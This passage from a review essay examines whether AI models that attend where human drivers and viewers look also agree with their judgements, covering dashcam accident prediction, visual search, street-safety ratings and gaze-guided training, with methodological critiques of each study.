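The most likely explanation is that only the late clips show drivers the evidence they need to agree. Drivers may all watch the road ahead in the early clips, when nothing yet suggests an accident, and then all watch the car that is about to hit something in the late ones. Their gaze is equally similar in both cases, but it can contribute to agreement in the late clips without producing it in the early ones.

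Some of the similarity may also have little to do with the traffic. The drivers looked at the centre of the screen for 0.6 seconds before each clip, so each short gaze recording had the same starting point. In *What has been missed for predicting human attention in viewing driving clips?*, viewers' gaze was strongly biased towards the centre and still matched closely after researchers had disrupted the normal spatial and temporal order of traffic videos. People can therefore look at similar places even when the events in a video are hard to follow. A high and stable correlation could hide smaller changes in how consistently drivers looked at the hazard itself.

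How much gaze and agreement diverge depends on how agreement is measured. If drivers answered "accident" on 11.5% of the earliest clips, as the rates assumed above imply, two drivers would agree on 80% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.125 would correspond to 82% raw agreement. The final kappa of 0.766 corresponds to about 88%. Raw agreement may have risen by only six percentage points because most drivers began with the same default answer, "no accident". The much larger rise in kappa means that drivers came to agree on which clips were dangerous. This kind of agreement is more useful for safety than a shared default, but the gaze correlation does not show when it developed.

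These figures compare periods rather than pairs of drivers, so within one period, drivers whose gaze was more alike might still have agreed more often. The paper doesn't report whether they did, although thirty drivers per clip would give 435 pairs to compare.

### A simulated fork in the road

In *Seeing What Matters*, Ryu, Ju and Wallraven used virtual reality to study an accident too dangerous to stage on a real road. Seventy-one people drove towards a fork, knowing that one branch led over a cliff. As they approached, trees suddenly blocked the safe branch, and they had to choose at once. Thirty other people watched short clips of these drives and predicted which way each driver would go. The researchers gave the same task to vision-language models and to models that process only images.

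People and models both predicted more accurately as the fork approached, and people did better than the models in every period except the last. But the models' attention ended up with little or no similarity to people's. Similarity was highest at the start for the vision-only models, then declined, and it peaked in the middle for the vision-language models. People shifted their attention to important parts of the scene as the event approached, while the models' attention stayed largely the same.

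This is stronger evidence of a separation between attention and judgment than the Attention-DADA results, because accuracy and attention similarity moved in opposite directions. The researchers did not compare people's and models' verdicts on each clip, but rising accuracy raises the minimum possible agreement. That minimum is 20% if people and models are each right on 60% of clips, and 60% if each is right on 80%.

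This may be because the task became easy in a way that did not depend on any one object. Close to the fork, the car's heading reveals much of the answer, and a model could pick this up from the whole image. People may have looked at the trees or the cliff for the same reason the drivers did, or because those features stand out. Either way, observers can reach the same answer from different evidence, as in the example of the van and the cyclist.

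The result may not extend to hazard detection in general. All 71 drives involved the same fork, so the study tested the models on only one scenario, with different drivers. The observers also predicted another person's choice rather than judging whether a situation was dangerous. A model could correctly predict that a driver will turn towards the cliff without identifying the turn as fatal.

### From finding the cue to choosing the action

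An observer who has identified the right object must still decide what to do about it. In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this step with 6,650 questions about single images from three driving datasets. Some questions ask which object matters most for the driving decision, or what state a given object is in. Others concern weather, lighting and special conditions such as roadworks. The rest ask what the best action is, or whether a proposed action is safe.

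Tang and colleagues score the answers as correct or incorrect, but two experienced drivers supplied the correct answers, and a third person settled disagreements. A still photograph has no later outcome to show which action was best, so a model's score on the decision questions is in effect its rate of agreement with these drivers. The study did not record gaze, so it did not directly measure attention similarity. The question about the most important object comes closest, because it tests whether the model and the drivers pick the same object.

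| Model | Most important object | Special conditions | Best action | Safety of a proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 46.4% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.9% | 25.6% | 49.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 68.1% | 37.6% | 54.7% | 38.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 65.6% | 33.6% | 40.9% | 35.5% |

The two Qwen models chose the same object as the drivers almost equally often, but the larger one matched their action more often, by 14 percentage points. Two models can therefore be about equally good at identifying what matters and still differ considerably in the actions they choose.

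Tang and colleagues also calculated correlations between the models' scores on the different tasks. Most were between −0.2 and 0.2. Only scores on the decision and object questions were mildly positively correlated. They conclude that better perception does not reliably lead to better decisions.

Correlations of this size can still matter in practice. If the larger Qwen model had a correlation of 0.2, the top of the range, between choosing the drivers' object and choosing their action on the same image, its scores in the table imply that it would choose the drivers' action on 62% of the images where it picked their object and on 40% of the others. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures would be 58% and 47%. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no link to a moderate one, but not with a link strong enough to use the choice of object as a substitute for the choice of action.

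The figure is somewhat higher across the 11 models that Tang and colleagues list. Scores for identifying the most important object and the best action correlate at 0.44, or 0.26 without the weakest model. Neither figure is precise with so few models, and the correlation may partly reflect that stronger models tend to do better on both tasks.

Another test used 60 pairs of images that look nearly alike. A model that is right on half of the single images would get both images in a pair right 25% of the time if its successes were independent. Almost all models got both right less often than independence would predict from their accuracy on single images. This can happen when a model gives the same answer to both images even though a small detail, such as a turn signal, changes the correct action. The drivers' decision depends on that detail, but a heatmap averaged over the whole image might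 hardly change with it.

Tang and colleagues also classified errors in the explanations that the two Qwen models wrote. Faulty logic was the most common problem, ahead of overlooked or misread visual cues, which fits the view that decisions often go wrong after perception. But the written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and some correct answers came with faulty explanations.

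*DRAMA-X* (2025), a test of risk assessment around pedestrians and cyclists, also supports the separation between attention and judgment. Models often failed to locate road users, but these errors did not carry over directly into their risk assessments. GPT-4o scored 2.2% on locating objects, against 48.5% for Qwen2.5. The test requires models to give an object's coordinates, which a model may do badly even if it has used the object in its answer. These errors are therefore weak evidence that the model missed the pedestrian.

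### Verdicts without gaze, and gaze without verdicts

A few other studies come close to the missing comparison. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels for dashcam images with human judgements, for example on how far buildings or plants block the view to the side at a junction. It reported agreement rates for three ways of prompting the model but used no gaze data. A model and a person who both called the view blocked might therefore have based this on the same wall or on different ones.

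Other tests measure performance. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports a gap of 18.2% between vision-language models and people on questions about series of driving images. Some commercial models were unsuitable for the test because of their safety restrictions, regardless of their ability. *NuRisk* (2025) compares models' risk ratings with reference levels. Its models, which include GPT-5-Mini, are slightly newer than most of Ryu and Wallraven's. It uses a weighted kappa that penalises an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. Kappa often measures agreement between people, but here it measures how closely a model matches the reference levels, not how closely it matches the judgments of people who viewed the same scenes.

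Newer driving models also predict gaze. Gou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Vision in Driving*, trained a model to predict both the sequence of places drivers look and whether a scene is risky. It classified 88.3% of scenes correctly, about nine and 17 percentage points more than two earlier models without explicit eye movements. Gou and colleagues take this as evidence that attention and risk perception are linked.

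At least part of the high score could have a simpler explanation. The risky frames come from one collection of driving videos and the safe frames from another, so a model could partly separate the two by image quality, camera position or type of road, without judging danger. The earlier models could have done the same, so this does not by itself explain the new model's lead. But the labels come from the category of the footage, not from the judgements of the people whose gaze was recorded. The study therefore measures how closely predicted gaze matches human gaze and how accurately the model labels risk, but not whether the model and those people agree about risk.

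*FocusDrive* (2026) tested gaze prediction on a collection that combines normal, safety-critical and accident footage, but tested driving plans on 12,146 scenarios from a separate simulation benchmark. Because the two tests used different scenes, a model could score well on both and still plan badly in the scenes where its predicted gaze was most human-like.

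## What other perception tasks find

Attention is hard to connect with judgement in driving, because a clip can contain several signs of danger and the right answer depends on what happens next. Visual search is a simpler task, in which a person looks for a given object, such as a stop sign in a photograph or a yellow square among blue ones, and says whether it is there. The object has one location and the answer is right or wrong, so researchers can score attention and outcome separately on the same image.

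### Searching the places that people search

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model's attention changes with its goal, as a person's does. Zhang gave 4,887 photographs to two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and set two tasks. In one, the model had to point to every location it would examine before deciding whether a given object was present. In the other, it had to point to the locations it would examine to remember the scene. Zhang compared these points with the fixations of ten people per task. The table gives the average correlation between the map of the model's points and the map of people's fixations.

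| | Qwen, object present | Gemma, object present | Qwen, object absent | Gemma, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and people both search | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Model searches, people try to remember | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Model and people both try to remember | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Model tries to remember, people search | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The models matched people better when both had the same goal. When the object is present, this could just mean that the model can find it, since people also look at a stop sign once they have found it. That cannot explain the match in photographs without the object, where a model has to know where a bottle, for example, would usually be. Qwen's written reasoning included places such as the table and the space behind the dishes.

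Zhang also subtracted each remembering map from the search map for the same photograph, then correlated the model's difference map with the people's. The subtraction cancels out any habit that affects both tasks equally, such as favouring the centre, so the remaining similarity goes beyond such habits. The average correlation was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma with the object present, and 0.31 and 0.25 with it absent.

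Like the coordinates in Wang and Vallejo's study, these points may reflect what the models have learned about human gaze rather than the visual information they used. *Do MLLMs Exhibit Human-like Perceptual Behaviors?* (2024) tests such knowledge directly, for example by asking which of two gaze sequences better fits a person searching for a microwave. Zhang also made maps from the models' internal attention weights. These maps matched people's gaze less closely, but similarity was still higher when the goals matched.

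These results measure attention similarity, not whether people and models gave the same answer. When the object is present, attention and answers should be closely linked, because pointing at a stop sign almost amounts to answering "present". When it is absent, a model can correctly answer "absent" after looking at different places than people did. Suppose people and Qwen were each right on 90% of both sets of photographs. Their agreement could be the same in both sets, even though attention similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.45.

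### Similar results from different gaze

The reverse also seems to occur, with similar performance but different gaze. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Kerkouri and colleagues, *Matched outcomes, divergent gaze*, as evidence that comparable performance can hide different strategies. The comparison concerns foveated models, which see fine detail only around a chosen point and so must move that point around the image, much as people move their eyes.

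This need not conflict with Zhang's result, because models can pick out the places that people examine without visiting them in the same order. Zhang compared the order of the models' points with the order of people's fixations, using the same points in shuffled order as a baseline. In the search task, the models' order matched people's hardly better than the shuffled order did. If two observers examine every plausible place before answering, the order should make little difference to the verdict, but it matters more if they stop early.

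A model and people can also get the same score while succeeding on different images. In *Feature-Based Language Guidance Facilitates Visual Search in Humans*, Madinei, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026) studied how describing a target's features in advance affected people and a foveated model. They scored both on detection and on how close their fixations came to the target. They compared conditions rather than individual images, so these comparisons don't show whether people and the model succeeded on the same images.

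Sarch and colleagues provide a comparison across models. They recorded people's gaze during 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects and searching photographs. To score a model, they turned the points it cited in its reasoning into a smooth map with density p, and compared this with a map u that is the same everywhere:

gaze score = (1/N) Σ log₂(p / u), summed over N human fixations

A score of 1 bit means the model's map makes human fixations twice as likely, on average, as the uniform map does. The five versions below all come from Qwen3-VL-8B, and none was trained on gaze.

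| Version | Accuracy | Gaze score, bits per fixation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| Trained on reasoning found by tree search | 58.4% | 0.53 |
| Trained on reasoning written by a larger model | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with cited points | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| Larger model's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 68.8% | 0.99 |

Across the five versions, accuracy and gaze score correlate at 0.83, though the fourth version is more accurate than the third and its gaze is less like people's. For comparison, one half of the human data predicted the other at 1.97 bits.

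Five related models cannot establish a general trend, and training may have improved both measures separately. The accuracy figures come from six public tests and the gaze scores from a separate set of 362 trials, so the comparison does not show that a model was more often right on the images where it cited the places people looked at. It also does not measure agreement with people's answers.

### Difficult for both, but not the same mistakes

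In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared answers on a much larger scale but did not measure the models' attention. They asked 1,250 people and three models whether a display contained a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional version. Each display had 4 to 256 items, and half of the displays contained the target. In the easiest searches, the target was the only yellow item. In harder ones, it shared its colour with some items and its shape with others, so only the combination identified it. The hardest search added textured yellow squares or cubes.

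Many of the same searches were difficult for people and models. Both did well when colour alone identified the target and worse when they had to combine features. Across 18 conditions (nine kinds of search, each in two and three dimensions), the error rates of people and models had a rank correlation of 0.82. The models' error rate correlated more strongly, at 0.91, with how long people took.

This correlation compares averages, so it does not show agreement on individual images. Suppose a person and a model are each wrong on 30 of 100 displays, half of which contain the target. They agree on all 100 if they make the same mistakes, but on only 40 if the person misses 30 targets and the model reports a target in 30 displays that have none.

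The models' actual mistakes partly resembled the second case. In the largest displays, people were more accurate when the target was absent than when it was present. The models did the opposite in the basic search for a combination of colour and shape. They missed the target in at most 9% of displays, but reported one in more than half of the large displays that had none. On those displays, a person who always answered correctly would have agreed with the models less than half the time.

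In other searches, the models leaned towards answering "absent". When the target differed from textured squares only in having a plain surface, they almost never reported a target that was not there, but they missed about half of the targets in the largest displays. Their "present" answers were nearly always right, so they did detect some targets despite the strong bias. As with the driver and model that weigh misses and false alarms differently, part of the disagreement may come from the threshold for answering "present" rather than from what the observer detected.

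Zhang and colleagues had about 25 human answers and 30 model answers for each of 6,300 images, so they could have compared answers image by image, but they pooled them into 18 averages to compute the correlations. The three models were lightweight models from 2025, and one ran with its reasoning step switched off, so their error rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

Human and model performance may correlate across conditions without similar processing. Zhang and colleagues point out that crowded or varied displays could be difficult for any observer. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4o found objects most easily when they were lit from below, as people do. Complexity does not explain this similarity as easily, because turning a picture upside down changes light from above into light from below without making the picture more complex. The paper suggests that models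 have learned from photographs that light usually comes from above, which would make objects lit from below stand out. This still shows only similar performance under similar conditions, and the paper does not measure gaze.

### Gaze and ratings on the same film clips

*Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) measured both attention and judgement, although the task had nothing to do with safety. It used 100 six-second clips from two films. Two hundred people watched each clip with sound and rated from 0 to 100 how relevant it was for predicting a given word. A second group of 200 watched without sound, and a third group of 200 only listened. Webcams recorded the gaze of everyone who watched.

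Kewenig and colleagues measured agreement by correlating each model's predictions with the average human rating across clips. Adding the pictures to the subtitles raised the correlation from about 0.16 to 0.42 for FLAVA, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from about 0.24 to 0.40 for GPT-4. An individual's ratings correlated at 0.58 with the average of everyone else's.

Kewenig and colleagues treat 0.58 as the ceiling and say that 0.42 is about 72% of the variance a model could explain. This overstates the result, because variance explained depends on the square of the correlation, and (0.42/0.58)² is 52%. The ceiling is also too low, since a model that reproduced the average rating exactly would correlate with it at 1. Predicting one person's rating of one clip was much harder. FLAVA explained only 7.6% of the variation in these ratings, while a perfect prediction of the average would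 explain roughly a third.

The gaze results are more encouraging. Attention maps from two models corresponded to human gaze and explained up to 70% of the variance between participants when the scene contained informative cues. In these scenes, attention also improved the match between the models' predictions and human ratings. These results fit the idea that shared attention matters most when part of the picture contains useful evidence.

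However, the claim that attention "drives" the match rests partly on a comparison of model designs. Kewenig and colleagues compared versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with and without attention. Correlations with human ratings were 0.04 to 0.09 higher for the versions with attention. This suggests that an attention mechanism helps, but not that it has to select what people look at, and the two designs also differ in other ways. Testing the effect of attention similarity would mean keeping the model fixed and checking whether its predictions were closest to human ratings on the clips where its attention map was closest to human gaze.

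### How safe a street looks

Judging whether a street looks safe is less like visual search, because there is no target to find and no correct answer. In *Decoding human safety perception with eye-tracking systems*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 127 people in Helsingborg, Sweden, pairs of street photographs from a set of 300. They asked which place looked safer and recorded where people looked.

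The model was a neural network trained on similar choices by more than 2,000 residents of Stockholm. They drew its attention maps with seven methods from the class activation mapping family, which combine the patterns a network detects in an image into a heatmap. They scored each method against human gaze in three ways. The first score is the overall difference between two heatmaps, and the second, LPIPS, uses another network to estimate how different they look. The third compares how strongly the maps highlight each of 150 kinds of object. The table shows four of the seven methods, including the best and worst on each score.

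| Method | Overall difference (lower is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Object similarity (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGradCAM | 0.329 | 0.574 | 0.016 |
| EigenCAM | 0.351 | 0.548 | 0.014 |
| GradCAM | 0.436 | 0.590 | 0.013 |
| GradCAMPlusPlus | 0.500 | 0.589 | 0.010 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that XGradCAM and EigenCAM come closest to human perception and may be more trustworthy. But all seven methods describe the same network, which gives each photograph the same safety score whichever method is used. The network therefore agrees with people equally often for every method, so differences between the methods cannot predict agreement.

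The conclusion also assumes that the network relies on the same parts of the image that people look at, which is part of what needs testing. A method is trustworthy if its map shows what the network used. If the network relied on the pavement while people looked at the buildings, an accurate map would score badly against gaze, and a misleading one could score well. EigenCAM is especially hard to interpret because it highlights the main pattern in the network's internal features, whether or not that pattern affects the safety score.

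Even the best methods did not match people closely. The object score is a cosine similarity, which for measurements like these normally runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1. The highest was 0.016, so the ranking by object score compares methods that are all close to zero. These scores may understate how much the maps had in common with where people looked. When Kang and colleagues examined some of the poorest matches, they found that EigenCAM sometimes highlighted a whole group of vehicles while people looked at one or two of them. In other cases, people looked at the texture of a building's front while the map highlighted the path.

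People looked little at the sky, even though it fills much of many street photographs, and more at signs, stairways and vehicles. Kang and colleagues link vehicles with streets that look unsafe. This could mean that people used the vehicles to judge the street, or that vehicles attract the eye and happen to be common in such streets.

The study did not test whether the network agreed with people more often where its map was closer to their gaze, although it had most of what it needed to do so. The network's scores imply a choice for every pair, which researchers could compare with the choice people made. Labels for single photographs would be less reliable. Each photograph took part in an average of 5.8 comparisons and counted as "safe" if people chose it at least three times. With six comparisons, a photograph that people were equally likely to choose or reject would have a 66% chance of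 being labelled "safe".

### Small targets and whole scenes

The location of the evidence probably explains part of the difference between tasks. All the evidence that a stop sign is present is in one small region, as it is when the van's turning wheel is the only sign of danger, so a model that looks where people look should be more likely to answer as they do. The appearance of a street depends on the buildings, light, traffic and people together, so the link between attention and agreement should be weaker for that task.

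Task difficulty also affects how closely attention and agreement can be linked. When colour alone gave the target away, the three models in the search experiment made errors on fewer than 5% of displays. If people did equally well, they and the models would agree on at least 90% of displays, however different their attention was. In the hardest searches, the models were wrong on 40% to 50% of the largest displays. Answers this close to guessing depend little on attention. The link can be strongest at moderate difficulty, when recognising the target depends mostly on attending to it.

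Targets in mammograms and baggage X-rays are also small, but they are rare, which can hide disagreement. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, and a screener and a model each flag 80% of the weapons and 5% of the harmless bags. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 90% of all bags but on only 68% of those with weapons, and Cohen's kappa is 0.10. An average over all 1,000 bags would come almost entirely from images with no target for both to look at.

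A radiologist who reads a whole chest X-ray looks for many abnormalities, so the full gaze record is a poor reference for a model that was asked about only one. Sadanandan and Behzadan avoided this problem by using radiologists' outlines of each finding, but their comparison did not include radiologists' gaze or radiologists' verdicts on the same questions.

Building sites involve both kinds of task. A missing guard rail is a small target, while the danger from a crane depends on where its load will pass and who will be underneath. The link between visual attention and agreement could therefore be strong for guard rails and weak for cranes, in which case an average over all hazards would describe neither well.

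### Facts and impressions

When a question has a factual answer, attention can also increase agreement by making both the person and the model more accurate. If looking in the right place raises the accuracy of each from 60% to 90%, their agreement rises from 52% to 82%, even if their errors are independent.

Impressions have no such common standard. Kang and colleagues note that one person asked which place looks safer may think of crime, while another thinks of traffic. Both could look at the same empty street and disagree, as participants in Lorenz and colleagues' study disagreed about the construction zone. A model trained on people's choices can learn the average standard, as the Stockholm network did, but it will still disagree with people whose standards differ from it.

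These differences fit the results so far, but the studies cannot show which of them matters. The searches have small targets and factual answers, while the street photographs are judged on an impression of the whole scene, so the location of the evidence and the kind of answer change together. The studies also use different models, maps and scores. Accident prediction helps separate the two factors because it involves a factual question about a whole scene. In Ryu and Wallraven's study, attention similarity was related to accuracy in only one of six comparisons, which suggests that a factual answer alone does not produce a strong link. The opposite combination would be a subjective rating of one small thing, such as how serious a crack in a wall looks. If observers who examined the same crack still gave very different ratings, the kind of answer would matter even when all the evidence was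 in one place.

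## Whether making a model look where people look changes its judgements

Attention similarity and agreement can rise together on easy scenes without either affecting the other. To rule this out, a researcher can steer the model's attention towards where people looked, keep everything else the same, and check whether its verdict moves towards theirs.

Researchers have tried to guide where a model looks by writing a prompt that tells it what to attend to, editing the image so that some regions stand out, or training the model with a penalty for attention that departs from human gaze. Prompts and edited images also work on commercial models, because they change only the input. The penalty requires gaze recordings and access to the model's weights, but the trained model can then judge new images without gaze data.

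If guidance changes verdicts only through attention, the effect of similarity on agreement is

effect = (agreement with guidance − agreement without) / (similarity with guidance − similarity without)

If guidance raises the correlation between the model's maps and human gaze from 0.30 to 0.40, and agreement from 60% to 65%, agreement rises by five percentage points for each 0.1 increase in correlation.

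Guidance usually changes more than where the model looks. A prompt to watch the vehicles also hints that they are dangerous, and blurring the cyclist removes evidence. A useful control is to repeat the procedure with people's gaze from a different image, or with a blob in the middle of the frame. If the control works equally well, the benefit did not come from where people looked in that scene.

### Prompts and edited images

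Ryu and Wallraven tried both methods on their dashcam clips. They added instructions such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" to the prompts, and edited the clips using the drivers' combined gaze maps. The table gives each model's macro F1 score, averaged over the five periods before the event.

| Model | No guidance | Prompts | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
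| o4-mini | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ryu and Wallraven report that prompts improved performance by 7% for open models and 6.5% for commercial ones, and that edited images improved it by about 4% for open models and less than 1% for commercial ones. These figures closely match the results for InternVL-3 and Gemini, which they rate the best open and commercial models. The average gain from prompts across all three open models was only about 2%. The percentages are relative, so InternVL-3's 7% gain is less than four points of F1.

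Each kind of guidance lowered the score in five of the 25 combinations of model and period. On the last clips, where the evidence is clearest, edited images lowered both commercial models' scores from 0.62 to 0.60. Many of the changes are small compared with the variation between wordings of the question. For example, prompts raised InternVL-3's score on the last clips by 0.05, but the 95% interval around its score extended more than 0.1 on either side.

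InternVL-3's attention similarity did not visibly change with either kind of guidance, so its performance improved without the change that was supposed to cause the improvement. The formula above would also divide by a number close to zero. However, the seven areas of interest may be too coarse to show a real change in attention.

A prompt can also raise macro F1 by making the model answer "accident" more often, without making it better at telling accident clips from normal ones. Suppose a model answers "accident" on 20% of accident clips and 10% of normal ones. If a prompt raises these rates to 30% and 20%, accuracy stays at 55%, but macro F1 rises from 0.49 to 0.52, about as much as InternVL-3 gained.

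The result for edited images is harder to interpret because Ryu and Wallraven describe the editing in two ways. When explaining their method, they describe multiplying pixel values by gaze-based weights, which strengthens the regions drivers looked at, but in their results they describe blurring objects in the periphery. Strengthening pixels would tend to raise the values of an input-times-gradient map in those regions even if the model became no more sensitive to them, because the map multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Blurring would instead remove details that drivers may have noticed without looking directly at them.

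The edited clips gave the models information from thirty people who had already watched the same scene, but the gains were small. Ryu and Wallraven compared guided models with unguided ones, but not with models guided by gaze from another clip or by a blob at the centre of the frame. They did not report whether guidance brought the models' judgements closer to the drivers'.

### A penalty for departing from human gaze

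Training makes it possible to change attention more directly. The usual approach is to minimise

L = L_task + λ D(A, H)

L_task is the ordinary training error, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. A is the model's attention map, H is the human map for the same image, and D measures the distance between them. The weight λ sets how much training favours matching human gaze over doing the task. Training is ordinary when λ = 0, and correct answers count for little when λ is very high. The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues is one version of this loss.

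The choice of D affects which differences matter. One common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the model's map first:

D(A, H) = Σ Aᵢ log(Aᵢ / Hᵢ)

If people split their attention equally between the van and the cyclist, a model that attends only to the van has a penalty of log(1/0.5) = 0.69. If people give the van 99% of their attention and a building 1%, a model that splits its attention equally between them has a penalty of 1.61. This version therefore penalises a model more for attending to things people ignore than for missing things they look at.

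The loss measures agreement with people's judgements only if the task labels come from people. The penalty also applies to a map, which may not show what the model used for its answer. A model could lower the penalty by making its map look more human while still basing its answer on other parts of the image.

### Predicting which way a driver turns

In an early driving study, *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers*, Koorathota, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict from a single frame whether a driver was about to turn left or right. One dataset came from ten people driving through a foggy virtual city, and the other was 728 frames from the DR(eye)VE collection of real driving. The correct answer was the turn the driver made, so accuracy here also measures agreement with that driver.

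Their gaze term rewards overlap between the model's attention and human gaze, rather than a match between them. It multiplies the attention on each patch of the image by the amount of human gaze there, adds the products, and averages the sum over all heads and layers. If 50% of the gaze falls on one patch, 30% on a second and 20% on a third, a model that copies these shares scores 0.38, while one that puts all its attention on the first patch scores 0.50.

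The table shows accuracy with and without the gaze term. The last row shows the accuracy of a simple rule, with no network, that predicted a turn towards the side of the frame where the driver looked more.

| | Real driving, all | Real driving, poor visibility | Virtual city, all | Virtual city, thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no gaze | 66.4% | 68.8% | 65.1% | 69.8% |
| 5 layers, no gaze | 70.0% | 70.6% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
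| 5 layers, with gaze | 70.0% | 69.2% | 67.3% | 73.4% |
| 12 layers, with gaze | 73.9% | 76.6% | 67.9% | 74.7% |
| Side the driver looked at | 50.5% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 71.2% |

Gaze training significantly improved the 12-layer network on real driving and in thick fog. But removing seven of the network's layers, without using any gaze data, produced nearly half as much improvement on real driving, and gaze training made no significant difference to the smaller network. At least part of the benefit of gaze training may therefore come from limiting what a large network can learn from a few hundred frames.

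In the virtual city, the driver's gaze often showed which way they would turn. In thick fog, the simple rule based on gaze did slightly better than the 12-layer network trained without gaze. Training a network on this gaze is partly training it on the driver's choice, so the improvement in the virtual city may show only that people look where they are about to go. That cannot explain the gain on real driving, where the simple rule did no better than chance.

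On real driving, the model's attention overlapped most with human gaze at a weight of λ = 0.8, which also gave the highest accuracy. At λ = 0.01 and 0.2, accuracy was 63% and 65%, slightly below the network without gaze. Koorathota and colleagues chose their best models by test accuracy, so luck may have contributed to the best result. With only the gaze term, accuracy inevitably fell to chance because the network then learned nothing about turns.

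They ran a random control on the images but not on the loss. They blanked out everything outside the area around the driver's gaze and trained a network on what remained. In the virtual city, the network predicted the turn correctly 63% of the time, compared with 53% when they moved the visible area at random. On real driving both versions were close to chance, so the area around the driver's gaze did not contain enough information to predict the turn. Training a network with shuffled gaze in the loss would have tested whether the gain on real driving depended on where each driver looked.

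### Learning to drive with human gaze

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded the gaze of twenty people driving through six scenarios in virtual reality. It trained one network to predict where people look, then used that network's maps to guide a second network that learned to brake and accelerate by reinforcement learning. The guidance was a penalty applied only during the first 500 steps of training, after which the driving network could change its attention freely.

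The agents were tested in a simulated town that was not part of the training. A run succeeded if the agent reached its destination without a collision. The third agent in the table first learned to copy people's driving, then continued with reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Success, following a car | Correlation with human map | Success, turning left | Correlation with human map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
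| Gaze-guided | 62% | 0.43 | 65% | 0.25 |
| No human data | 18% | 0.24 | 33% | 0.18 |
| Copied people's driving first | 46% | 0.32 | 23% | 0.21 |

Gaze guidance raised both success and attention similarity, although success varied widely across each agent's five training runs. Similarity remained modest, with the gaze-guided agents scoring 0.13 and 0.20 on NSS, where chance is zero.

The agent that copied people's driving also had slightly more human-like attention than the one without human data, even though it never received gaze data. Learning to act as people do may therefore make a model's attention more human-like, whereas gaze guidance is meant to test whether human-like attention makes a model act more as people do. With five runs per agent, differences of 0.08 and 0.03 are weak evidence for this effect of learning on attention.

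Zhuang and colleagues also found that, across all the trained agents, similarity accounted for 38% of the variation in reward in the left-turn scenario and 13% in the car-following scenario, where the link was not statistically significant. This analysis combines agents trained by three methods, so the results could reflect differences between the methods rather than a link between attention and driving within each one.

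In their most useful control, they replaced the human maps with random masks or with class activation maps, which a network generates without gaze data. They did this in four scenarios where pedestrians or vehicles are hidden from view.

| Guidance | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 66% | 72% | 84% | 79% | 75% |
| Class activation maps | 63% | 63% | 83% | 77% | 72% |
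| Random masks | 23% | 43% | 72% | 65% | 51% |
| None | 21% | 59% | 75% | 70% | 56% |

Random masks did not help on average, so the guidance has to highlight something relevant. But the machine-made maps produced about 80% of the gain that human gaze did, and the remaining difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the benefit seems to come from directing the model's attention to pedestrians and vehicles, which does not require knowing where people look.

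Zhuang and colleagues did not use shuffled gaze or a central blob as guidance, but they did check that the guidance maps were more than a central blob. The maps correlated with real gaze at 0.46, compared with 0.16 for the blob. The researchers measured how well the agents drove, but not whether the agents braked or accelerated when the participants would have.

Gou and colleagues give an example of what gaze training is supposed to achieve. When a driver turned right, their model's predicted gaze moved to the cyclist and pedestrians at the side, as the driver's gaze did, while the gaze predicted by other models stayed on the road or the background. They take this as strong support for their theory that eye movements serve risk assessment, but one example is not strong support. It also does not show whether the model would have judged the scene differently if its predicted gaze had stayed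 on the road.

### Describing first-person video

*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) applied the penalty to vision-language models that use video from a head-mounted camera to describe what the wearer is doing or predict what they will do next. Pani and Yang put the model's map first in the Kullback-Leibler penalty and trained five open models with and without it.

The model's attention became more human-like. The share of its ten most-attended patches that fell within the human gaze map rose from 42% to 68%. Its descriptions also improved, by 9 to 10 points out of 100 for predictions and 5 to 7 points for current activities. They improved less on a second collection of videos, which the models had not seen in training.

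The extra attention layer does not explain these gains. With the same layer but λ = 0, the best model scored 63 for predictions, slightly below the original's 65. At λ = 100 it scored 75, and raising λ to 1,000 lowered the score to 74. Pani and Yang suggest that too strong a penalty can keep a model from using relevant regions that people did not look at.

The scores measure how similar in meaning each description was to one written by GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. People reviewed these reference descriptions and removed poor sequences, but did not write the descriptions themselves. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with GPT-4V's account of the video, which is only indirect evidence of accuracy or of agreement with people.

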